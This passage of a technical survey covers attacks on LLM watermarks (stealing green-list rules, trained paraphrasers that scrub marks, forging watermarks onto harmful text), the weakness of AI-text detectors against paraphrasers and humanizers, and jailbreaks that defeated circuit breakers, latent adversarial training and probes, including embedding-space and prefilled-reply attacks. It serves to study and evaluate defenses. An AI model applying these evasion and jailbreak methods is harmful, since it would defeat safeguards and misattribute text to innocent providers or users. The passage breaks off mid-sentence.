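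*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) attacks SelfHash, a version of the watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had recommended as a good compromise. Its green lists depend on three preceding tokens and on the candidate token itself. The attacker knows the design but not the key, and has no access to the detector. The attacker estimates which tokens are likely to be green in a given context by comparing the watermarked model's output with an ordinary model's. Jovanović and colleagues call this stealing the watermark, and it cost them less than $50 in query fees at January 2024 prices.

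An attacker can use the stolen rules for two purposes. In removal (or scrubbing), a paraphraser avoids tokens that are probably green, so that text from the served model passes as human. In forgery (or spoofing), a different model favours these tokens, so that the detector attributes its text to a provider that had nothing to do with it. Jovanović and colleagues measured both at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and counted an attack as successful only if the text was also of acceptable quality:

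| What determines the green list | Removal, ordinary paraphrase | Removal with stolen rules | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the list is fixed (Unigram) | 11% | 94% | 79% |
| One preceding token | 26% | 85% | 82% |
| SelfHash | 2% | 90% | 81% |
| Sum over three preceding tokens | 79% | 98% | 54% |

These figures come from one of their sets of writing prompts, with Llama-2-7B as the watermarked model. The texts in the removal tests averaged more than 1,000 tokens before paraphrasing, so the 2% for SelfHash supports the claim that long texts stay detectable after an ordinary paraphrase. Even five rounds of paraphrasing removed the watermark from no more than 32% of the texts in any of the main tests. Length gave little protection when the attacker had stolen the watermark's rules. For the version that uses one preceding token, the attacked texts typically had fewer green tokens than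 chance would produce, so making them longer would move them further from the detection threshold. With SelfHash, the attacked texts usually still had slightly more green tokens than chance would produce.

The table also shows that the scheme in the last row was the hardest to forge but the easiest to remove by paraphrasing. The others resisted paraphrasing better, but only when the attacker had not stolen their rules. Once the rules were stolen, the supposed trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal disappeared.

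These attackers know more than the human rewriters of 2023 did, so the results fall outside the threat model in *On the Reliability of Watermarks*. But that threat model depended on keeping the design secret. Athalye and colleagues had already held that image defenses should, at minimum, consider an attacker who knows the design and can send queries, and by that standard using the stolen rules is a fair test.

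Forgery may be the more serious problem for a provider. Jovanović and colleagues learned the watermark's rules from harmless replies, then had a model that was less likely to refuse write harmful texts carrying the watermark. When the watermarked model was a version of Llama that had refused every harmful request, this worked for 87% of them. A detector would then attribute the harmful text to the wrong company, or to the wrong customer if the watermark also encodes who made the request. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested switching between several secret keys to make the lists harder to learn, but Jovanović and colleagues could still forge watermarks.

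*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proposes a scheme called SEEK that, in its developers' own tests, lost less of its signal to paraphrasing than the green-list watermark and was harder to forge. The same tests show that forgery can be simple. A model trained to imitate watermarked text also learned the watermark's pattern, and for one green-list version the detector accepted between 37% and 85% of the model's output as genuine, depending on the dataset. *DITTO* (2025) makes this kind of imitation its main attack, on the grounds that earlier work had mostly treated forgery as a by-product of watermark stealing.

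### Paraphrasers trained against a watermark

An attacker doesn't need to see any of the watermarked model's output in advance. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained small open-weight models to paraphrase text so that it loses the watermark but keeps its quality. They watermarked the training text with their own keys, so the paraphrasers couldn't learn the provider's green lists and had to learn to remove the watermark whatever the key.

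Diaa and colleagues used four watermarks, including the green-list scheme and one that Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues described in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The second scheme leaves the overall probabilities of the model's words unchanged. Its developers could still detect it in 35 tokens of ordinary model output after randomly editing 40–50% of them, but this was a static test, in which the edits were not adapted to the watermark. They also found the scheme weaker against some automated paraphrasing.

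The paraphrasers evaded detection, at a false positive rate of 1%, in at least 96.6% of cases on the watermark they were trained on and at least 94.3% on the other three. Training took less than seven hours on one GPU and cost under $10. On text from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B with one of the watermarks, Llama-2-7B without special training evaded detection 61.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 86.1%. Versions of Llama-2-7B trained on other watermarks evaded it 90.9% to 97.6% of the time, with slightly better quality ratings than GPT-3.5.

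Diaa and colleagues suggest that the training carries over because all four schemes mark individual tokens. A paraphraser that avoids repeating sequences of tokens and changes as many words as needed will weaken any of them. In the worked example, it reduces the share of tokens in which the signal survives below 30%, without using any information about which tokens are green.

This also affects the argument that a watermark can be detected if the text is long enough. After an ordinary paraphrase of a green-list text, the median p-value at 500 tokens was 0.10 (z of about 1.3), meaning that one in ten unmarked texts would score at least as high. After a trained paraphrase it was 0.4 (z of about 0.25). If the share of green-list tokens stays constant, the detector would need around 5,000 tokens to reach z = 4 after the ordinary paraphrase and more than 100,000 after the trained one. The signal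 may still be there, but few texts submitted for checking will be as long as a novel.

The weak point of these results is how quality was measured. An eight-billion-parameter language model graded the rewrites, and Diaa and colleagues acknowledge that such grades are noisy and may differ from human judgement.

### Whether every watermark can be removed

The attacks described so far succeeded against particular schemes, so a better one might resist them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no scheme can be both strong and unnoticeable. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without clearly reducing quality. Their proof uses the following premises:

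1. The attacker only needs a different text that answers the request equally well. A student who wants a good essay doesn't care whether it says the same as the original.
2. The attacker can judge whether a text is as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality oracle, and suggest that the watermarked model itself could serve as one, because checking a text should be easier than writing it.
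3. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A weaker model can do this by filling in a few missing words.
4. A long series of such changes can lead from the original to practically any other good answer, and does so reasonably fast.
5. Only a small fraction of all good answers carry the watermark. This follows from the requirement of few false positives.

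The attacker repeatedly makes a random change to the text and undoes it if it reduces quality. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on where the walk began, and it probably no longer carries the watermark, because few good answers do. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the type of watermark.

"Enough steps" has a precise meaning. The walk has a transition matrix, which lists the probabilities of moving from each text to each other text. Let λ be the absolute value of its second-largest eigenvalue, a number between 0 and 1. The number of steps needed is at most proportional to

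1/(1 − λ) · ln(1/(π_min·ε))

where ε is now how far the walk may still be from having forgotten its start, and π_min is the probability of the text that the finished walk visits least often. If λ is 0.5, the first factor is 2, and if λ is 0.9999, it is 10,000. The proof is valid in either case, but only in the first is the attack practical.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks with Llama-2-7B. It reduced the average z score of the green-list scheme from 6.2 to 1.6 and that of Unigram from 8.2 to 1.5. GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers, because they will be better judges. They also imagine a model that can follow extremely detailed requests. A user could add arbitrary conditions until only one good answer satisfies them all, leaving the model no freedom to hide a watermark.

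Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the second and fourth premises. The set of texts was too large for them to compute λ, so they checked whether the walk's starting point could still be identified from its result. They took two answers to the same request, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. The models identified the origin in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases required stronger models. The walk had therefore not come close to covering the set of good answers.

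Harel-Canada and colleagues also collected human judgements on 795 altered texts and compared automatic judges with them. The best judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. An attacker with such a judge will accept some bad changes, and their effects accumulate. The full attack, run on three watermarks, removed the mark 26.1% of the time on average. The success rate fell to 10.5% after people checked whether the texts had kept their quality.

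This is good evidence that the proof doesn't describe what attackers could do with the models of 2024, but weaker evidence that watermarks are robust. Losing all trace of the starting text is enough to remove a watermark, but it isn't necessary. A paraphrase usually keeps the original's argument and examples, so anyone can tell where it came from, yet its green tokens may be gone. The random walk is also a poor attack compared with what the strongest attacker could do, because it doesn't use the scheme's design. The trained paraphrasers do use it, and they evaded detection more than three times as often, though the watermarks tested were mostly different.

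Human reviewers rejected about 60% of the successes that the automatic judge had accepted, which is still a reason to distrust the highest success rates. If people rejected the same proportion of the rewrites by Diaa and colleagues, the success rate would fall from about 97% to 39%, which would still be too high for a detector meant to catch determined cheats. The actual drop is probably smaller, because a single paraphrase doesn't accumulate errors over hundreds of edits, but confirming this would require human review.

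### Watermarks in use

In early 2024, Jovanović and colleagues knew of no publicly deployed language model with a watermark. Google DeepMind has since deployed one, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The model draws several candidates for the next token and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a function that depends on the key and the preceding tokens gives every candidate a random score, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances. The final winner becomes the next token. Marked text therefore contains tokens with unusually high scores, and the detector averages these scores much as the green-list detector counts green tokens. In one setting, the watermark leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged when averaged over the random scores.

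SynthID-Text's developers claim that it preserves quality, detects marked text accurately and hardly slows the model down. In a live test covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses, they found no loss of quality in users' ratings. They don't claim that the watermark survives a determined attacker, and they acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens it. Diaa and colleagues report that their additional tests on SynthID-Text agreed with the results for their four main watermarks. The developers had already admitted this weakness, so it doesn't count as a broken claim in the sense used for the image defenses.

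Many people make no effort to hide machine-written text when they copy it into an email, a web page or a homework assignment. They may change a few words, but a watermark survives that well. In a text of 1,000 tokens with a strict green-list watermark, someone who knew the lists could change 200 tokens in the most damaging way and still leave a z score of 6.3. Zhang and colleagues consider strong watermarks impossible but list several uses for weak ones: keeping machine-written text out of training data, tracing an unaltered text to its source, and making cheating less convenient. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly say that hiding machine-written text used to take no effort and now takes some. Forgery limits even these uses, because a positive result doesn't prove that the provider's model wrote the text.

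In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Under the version adopted in 2024, this duty was to start on 2 August 2026, and the EU changed parts of the Act's timetable in 2026. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, taking into account costs, the limitations of each type of content and the state of the art, but the Act doesn't prescribe watermarks or a minimum detection rate. A provider of a text generator could plausibly argue that no known watermark reliably survives a paraphraser trained against it. The provider would find it harder to justify a watermark that disappears after light editing, since the green-list scheme could withstand such editing in 2023.

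## Detecting AI text without a watermark

A watermark identifies text only from providers that add one. Teachers and editors usually can't count on a watermark being there, so they need detectors that work without one. The three main kinds are trained classifiers, statistical tests and searches of stored output. Paraphrasing, which weakens watermarks, has weakened all three too.

### Classifiers, statistical tests and retrieval

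A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from labeled examples to tell AI text from human text. In 2019, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognize the output of its own GPT-2. Classifiers need many examples, and *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that they tend to overfit to the topics in those examples and need retraining for each new language model.

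Statistical tests need no labeled examples. DetectGPT relies on the fact that a model mostly chooses wording it considers probable, so small changes usually make its text less probable. Changes to a human text can make it more or less probable. To test a passage x, DetectGPT has a second model replace a few words in many copies of it, and computes

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where p is the probability under the suspected model and x̃ an altered copy. It then divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities. Suppose a passage has a log probability of −300, and its copies average −320 with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 20/8, or 2.5, which suggests that the model wrote the passage. A human passage might score close to 0.

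DetectGPT needs the suspected model's probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Another model's probabilities can be used instead, with some loss of accuracy. DetectGPT also has to run the model on every altered copy of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids these repeated runs by comparing each token with the alternatives the model could have chosen.

The third method, retrieval, requires the provider to store everything its model writes. To check a text, the provider searches the stored outputs for a close match. Only the provider can run this search, which can't detect text from other companies' models or from open-weight models run on private computers.

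Detectors are often compared by AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. This is the same measure as the AUC used for membership inference. On fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier statistical test. But a teacher has to decide about individual students, and a false accusation can do serious harm. If humans wrote 9,000 of 10,000 essays, a false positive rate of 1% means 90 false accusations, however many of the 1,000 AI essays the detector catches.

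Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, which they thought was probably still too high in practice. DetectGPT caught 67% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions when allowed to wrongly flag 20% of human answers, but only about 1% when allowed to wrongly flag 1%.

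### DIPPER and the retrieval defense

Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, to test detectors. They trained it on novels that had been translated into English more than once, treating two translations of the same paragraph as paraphrases. During training, DIPPER received sentences from one translation in shuffled order, the surrounding text, and two numbers measuring how much the wording and order differed between the translations. It learned to produce the matching sentences from the other translation. Users can set the two numbers to control how heavily DIPPER rewrites a text.

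Heavy paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% on GPT-2's 300-token continuations of Wikipedia articles. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, 94% of the paraphrases were as close to the originals as human paraphrases typically are. If 1,000 of 10,000 student essays were AI-written and paraphrased this way, DetectGPT would catch 46 of them and still wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 human-written essays, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be false.

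Retrieval was their proposed defense, because a paraphrase changes the wording of a text much more than its content. Krishna and colleagues tested it on answers to questions, again at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, paraphrased | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
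| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Retrieval from 3,000 stored answers | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 96.2% |

OpenAI's classifier detected only slightly fewer of GPT-3.5's answers than before, but it had already been missing most of them. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

A real provider would have to search far more than 3,000 answers, and in a larger database more human texts will resemble some stored output by chance. When the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases that retrieval found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% in a collection based on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. Retrieval needed texts of at least about 50 tokens. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT then had about 2 billion visits a month, so even their largest database represented less than 1% of a month's use.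 They thought storage would be manageable, at about five terabytes a month, but acknowledged a privacy risk, since each search reveals something about other users' conversations.

### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Krishna and colleagues had paraphrased each text only once and expected repeated paraphrasing to change the meaning too much. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran DIPPER on its own output for up to five rounds. Retrieval found almost all the texts after one round, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. The database held only 1,000 AI texts, so its size can't explain the failure. The same attack reduced detection of the green-list watermark from over 99% to below 20%.

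This breaks retrieval only if the paraphrase still says what the original said. If it doesn't, the search is right not to find it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) raised this question, and Sadasivan and colleagues' human ratings answer it only in part. After five rounds, the text was rated as keeping all or most of its content in 61% of ratings, compared with 70% after one round. The share of ratings indicating a significant loss of content is thus about the same as the share of texts that retrieval missed. These may be largely the same texts, but the ratings can't confirm this because the raters judged output from a different model. Another test suggests that more of the content survived. A model that answered questions about a passage was right 97% of the time with the original passages and 95.5% after five rounds.

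Sadasivan and colleagues also found a way to use retrieval to falsely accuse people of using AI. When they had the provider's model paraphrase human essays, the paraphrases entered the database, and the detector then flagged the originals every time. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting who may search the database, but that doesn't stop anyone from adding to it.

Paraphrasing weakened trained classifiers less than DetectGPT in these experiments. One round with a small paraphraser lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598, while the detection rate of OpenAI's 2019 classifier, at a false positive rate of 1%, fell only from 100% to about 92%. That rate fell to 80% when the attacker could see the classifier's scores for ten paraphrases and keep the best one. These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its introduction reports larger drops. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that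 some classifiers did well because their training data included the human texts used in the test.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, however clever. Let H be the probability distribution of human texts and M that of AI texts. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that H and M give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. Then

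AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the definition of TV. A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against the false positive rate gives a line that starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula.

If TV is 0.3, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045, or about 0.76. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector could catch at most 31% of AI texts. If half of all texts are AI-written, that detector would be wrong about 35% of the time, according to a formula in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Catching 90% of AI texts at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

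Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may have more than one text to judge. Suppose 65% of AI texts and 35% of human texts share some feature, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.3, and judging one text by this feature gives the right answer 65% of the time. With 25 independent texts from the same source, judging by whether most of them have the feature gives the right answer 94% of the time. The TV between sets of 25 texts is about 0.88, and the limit on AUROC rises to 0.99. In general, the TV between sets approaches 1 exponentially as texts are added, and the number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for single texts.

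In their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it could judge two texts together. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. However, the sentences of one essay aren't independent, and *Who Wrote This?* notes that more text doesn't guarantee that the error will approach zero. The reply therefore works best for something like a social media account with hundreds of posts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) draws the same distinction between judging many samples and judging a single one, as a teacher with one essay usually must.

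Both results are correct, but neither establishes how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models improve. Their evidence is that it shrank from the smallest to the largest version of GPT-2, measured on a drastically simplified vocabulary, and in small networks trained on artificial text. Mitchell and colleagues objected that DetectGPT still did well on the largest public models of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a detector can succeed with enough text, but nobody has the exact knowledge of both distributions that their ideal detector requires.

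Krishna and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't apply to retrieval, because retrieval searches a database and doesn't depend on the quality of the text. With a database, the comparison is between human texts and the texts a provider has stored. TV between them is close to 1, because a human is very unlikely to write any of the stored texts. Paraphrasing reduces that advantage by producing texts that aren't in the database.

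### Humanizers and current detectors

Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors mistake it for human writing. Developers of detectors have responded by training them on such rewrites. RADAR, for example, trains a classifier and a paraphraser against each other, much as Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers against an attack. RADAR's developers found that it outperformed earlier detectors on text from eight language models, according to *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025).

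*DAMAGE* (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many existing detectors failed to catch the text they produced. It also introduced a new detector and reported that it withstood a model fine-tuned to evade it. This attack was adaptive, but the detector's own developers ran it. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reported an attack that drastically lowered detection rates across different detectors, usually with little or no loss of text quality.

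RADAR did poorly in a later test by other researchers. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had AI models rewrite 92 passages from US federal agencies, then ran the results through an open-weight humanizer. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human originals. RADAR flagged 5% of the humanized texts, the same rate as for the human originals. Fast-DetectGPT and OpenAI's 2019 classifier each caught about 20%, and Binoculars, a statistical test that compares the probabilities of two models, caught 8%. Jev, a general-purpose model that they asked who had written the text, caught 57%. At its default threshold, however, Jev called 24% of the human originals AI-written.

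Rewriting AI text doesn't always help an attacker evade detection. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model never lowered any detector's AUROC, apparently because the model added its own traces of AI writing.

Commercial detectors are harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from their vendors. In an independent test, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tried two of them on the abstracts of 642 academic papers, though one vendor, Pangram, provided access to its detector. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each abstract in three ways, then ran the results through a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI:

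| | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts from 2013–15 flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts from 2023–25 flagged | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI versions of the 2023–25 abstracts missed | 13.5% | 38.4% |
| The same AI versions missed after humanizing | 96.6% | 96.1% |

The vendors claim false positive rates below 1%. None of the 306 older abstracts, which predate today's language models, were flagged. That is consistent with the claim, but in a sample this small, a true rate of up to about 1% could also have produced no false positives. The flags on recent abstracts may be correct, since some researchers probably used AI, but they varied by field. Pangram flagged 2% of abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology.

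These results also give a lower bound on TV. Pangram missed only 2.6% of the new abstracts Gemini wrote from the older articles, and it flagged none of the human originals. Since a detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, TV must be around 0.97 or higher for these texts, allowing for sampling error. A capable model's ordinary output can therefore still be very different from human writing. The failure after humanizing shows only that these two detectors no longer find the difference, which may still exist.

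Humanizers probably don't always work this well. Wang and colleagues also analysed a public leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors rated the output of 11 humanizers. The average probability the detectors gave to human authorship ranged from 96% for the most evasive tool to 13% for the least evasive, Undetectable AI. The same brand had defeated both detectors in the test by Karr and colleagues, but the two tests used different kinds of text and different measures, and possibly different versions of the products. A detector's error rate against one humanizer in one month may be a poor guide to its error rate against other humanizers or in later months.

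Each of the 11 humanizing tools also changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of these changes only reworded phrases in quotation marks, but counting only numbers and names, the range was still 11% to 58%. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether their humanized abstracts were still accurate, so some of the texts that escaped detection may have been too inaccurate for a careful author to use.

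For schools, light editing may be a bigger problem than evasion. When Gemini only reworded recent abstracts, without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 80% of the results and GPTZero 49%. A student who wrote an essay and had a model polish it, which some schools allow, could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submitted a humanized AI essay. Karr and colleagues advise schools not to treat a detector's score as sufficient evidence of misconduct, and to look at drafts and revision histories as well.

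## Circuit breakers and other defenses on internal representations

Detectors check a text after a model has written it, but a safeguard against dangerous help has to act earlier. Refusal training and prompt filters respond mostly to the wording of a request, and attackers keep finding new wordings. However, if a model explains how to make a poison, its activations must carry information about that poison, whatever the prompt. A safeguard that acts on these activations might therefore stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

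In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that defenders using circuit breakers, a method named after the switches that interrupt an electric current, need only good examples of the harmful output that attackers want and don't have to foresee every attack.

### Rerouting harmful activations

The method resembles RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, but it targets harmful output of all kinds. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned models on two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, both written by a model without safeguards. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and material used to test whether models refuse too often.

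Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a text x at a chosen layer, and h′(x) the activations of the model in training. The loss is

L_reroute = ReLU( h(x)·h′(x) / (‖h(x)‖·‖h′(x)‖) ), for x in the circuit-breaker set

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖, for x in the retain set

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + α(t/2T)·L_retain

where t is the current training step, T the total number of steps and α a constant. The fraction in the first line is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if h is (3, 4), an h′ of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96, and an h′ of (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing once the two are at right angles. As with RMU, the later layers can do little with the new activations, so the model produces gibberish or breaks off. At the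 first step only the rerouting loss counts, and by the last step both losses have equal weight.

When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss here, with its fixed random vector, training failed to converge.

Models that already refuse harmful requests posed a difficulty, because their activations on such requests mostly lead to a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. The model then processed text it would normally produce only after a successful jailbreak, and the training rerouted those activations. Zou and colleagues also added refusals to the retain set for Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that the model would keep refusing.

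The training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. It rerouted activations at layers 10 and 20 and updated only a small set of added weights. In one test, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 on, the activations differed sharply from the original model's before the model had generated any text of its own.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with plain requests and nine kinds of attack. They compared it with adversarial training on one of the two models. The attack success rates included these:

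| Test | Mistral-7B | With adversarial training | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Automated search for a character string (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Start of a compliant reply supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
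| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The adversarially trained model, which was trained on GCG attacks, resisted them slightly better than the model with circuit breakers but did much worse against most other attacks. Circuit breakers lowered scores on standard benchmarks of general ability by less than 1%, but they raised the share of harmless requests from real users that Llama-3 refused from 2.2% to 6.2%.

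The same method made models more robust to altered images and to requests for harmful actions. Llama-3 carried out 14% of the harmful requests, down from 82%, when an attacker forced it to begin its reply with a call to a software tool. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its representations. Only one of the attacks on Cygnet succeeded at all, and it required access to the weights.

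These were good results against attacks not used in training, but most of the attacks were general methods not designed to defeat circuit breakers. The protection also depended on which harms the training covered. Models trained on a single category, such as cybercrime, were less protected against harms that had little in common with it, so defenders still have to anticipate the harms even if they may not have to anticipate the attacks.

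### Perturbing activations and reading them

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on activations, but it keeps refusals as the defense and tries to make them harder to dislodge. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into a part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an answer. Each round of training has two steps:

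1. Find the small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer ỹ most likely: δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer y anyway, by lowering L(g(f(x) + δ*), y).

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adapts the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues by perturbing the network's internal activations instead of input pixels. Sheshadri and colleagues expected it to generalise better than training on attack prompts, because activations represent a text more abstractly than its wording. In earlier versions of LAT, the perturbations only pushed the model away from the good answer. Training with perturbations that pushed it toward a particular harmful answer defended about as well against some attacks and much better against others.

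An attack that supplies the start of a compliant reply succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Further refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and adding LAT and a similar method for the model's input cut it to 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that they could still jailbreak the model by hand, though with some difficulty.

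An activation probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. Developers train a small classifier to distinguish activations on harmful text from those on harmless text. The classifier checks each token as the model writes, and software stops the reply if the classifier flags harmful text. A probe needs little computation because the model has already produced the activations. It suits served models, since anyone running a downloaded model can leave the probe out.

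Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers on Llama-3, with both refusing harmless requests at the same rate. Over five tests, the average attack success rate was 32.6% without either defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. They cautioned that their attackers didn't know about the probes. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that, in research settings, attackers who adapted to detectors that read activations have evaded them.

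### Three changes to an embedding attack

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. A typed prompt can only produce the embeddings of existing tokens, but someone who has the weights can feed the model any vectors, including ones that correspond to no word. An embedding-space attack searches for vectors that make the model comply. It can follow the gradient smoothly, like an attack on the pixels of an image, whereas a search over words has to jump from one token to another. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that such attacks bypass safety training more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning, and that they can extract supposedly unlearned information.

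Zou and colleagues tested an embedding attack as a stand-in for the worst case. With circuit breakers in place, it succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests to Mistral and 9.6% to Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low, because an attacker who can change the input without limit should almost always succeed. Athalye and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to image classifiers.

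Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the original test, each of which corrected a different kind of error:

- They replaced the rule for updating the vectors, because the original search was very sensitive to the size of its steps. A badly tuned attack had made the defense look strong.
- They started the search from an ordinary sentence instead of a row of identical letters. With the old starting point, the model would begin to comply and then go on printing that letter. The test had credited the defense with a fault in the attack, which anyone reading the failed replies could have noticed.
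- They judged 20 replies per request, produced at intervals during the search, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The original test had measured how often a single attempt works, but an attacker can keep the best of many.

The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. With the third, both reached 100%.

Schwinn and Geisler made these changes without tuning the attack any further. Counting the best of 20 replies also gives an automatic judge more chances to label a harmless reply as harmful, so they checked a sample by hand. They found one such error, but other replies to the same request really were harmful. The judge had also missed some harmful replies, so it probably didn't inflate the result.

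### Whether circuit breakers failed by their own standard

Schwinn and Geisler, like Zou and colleagues before them, call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat model for served models, whose users can't feed in their own vectors. The attack is realistic for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so the result doesn't reveal a weakness specific to circuit breakers. But Zou and colleagues had offered their low attack success rates as evidence of robustness, and a better attack under the same threat model removed that evidence.

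Their main claim was that circuit breakers dramatically improve robustness to prompts that try to extract harmful content. They limited this claim to single-turn conversations, meaning one message and one reply. Because the claim is about prompts, a text attack can refute it but an embedding attack can't. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench using only prompts, which a second model had learned to write by trial and error.

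However, the original figures were correct for the attacks that produced them. When other researchers ran six existing automated attacks on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, only 8.3% of requests succeeded under even one of them. Like the image defenses, circuit breakers resisted attacks designed before them but failed against one tuned to beat them.

### Human testers and longer conversations

The figure of 8.3% comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, who mainly wanted to know how the defenses would hold up against people. They hired experienced testers and gave them a chat window, without access to weights or probabilities. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one. At least one other person and then a language model had to confirm each success. All the defended models were versions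 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

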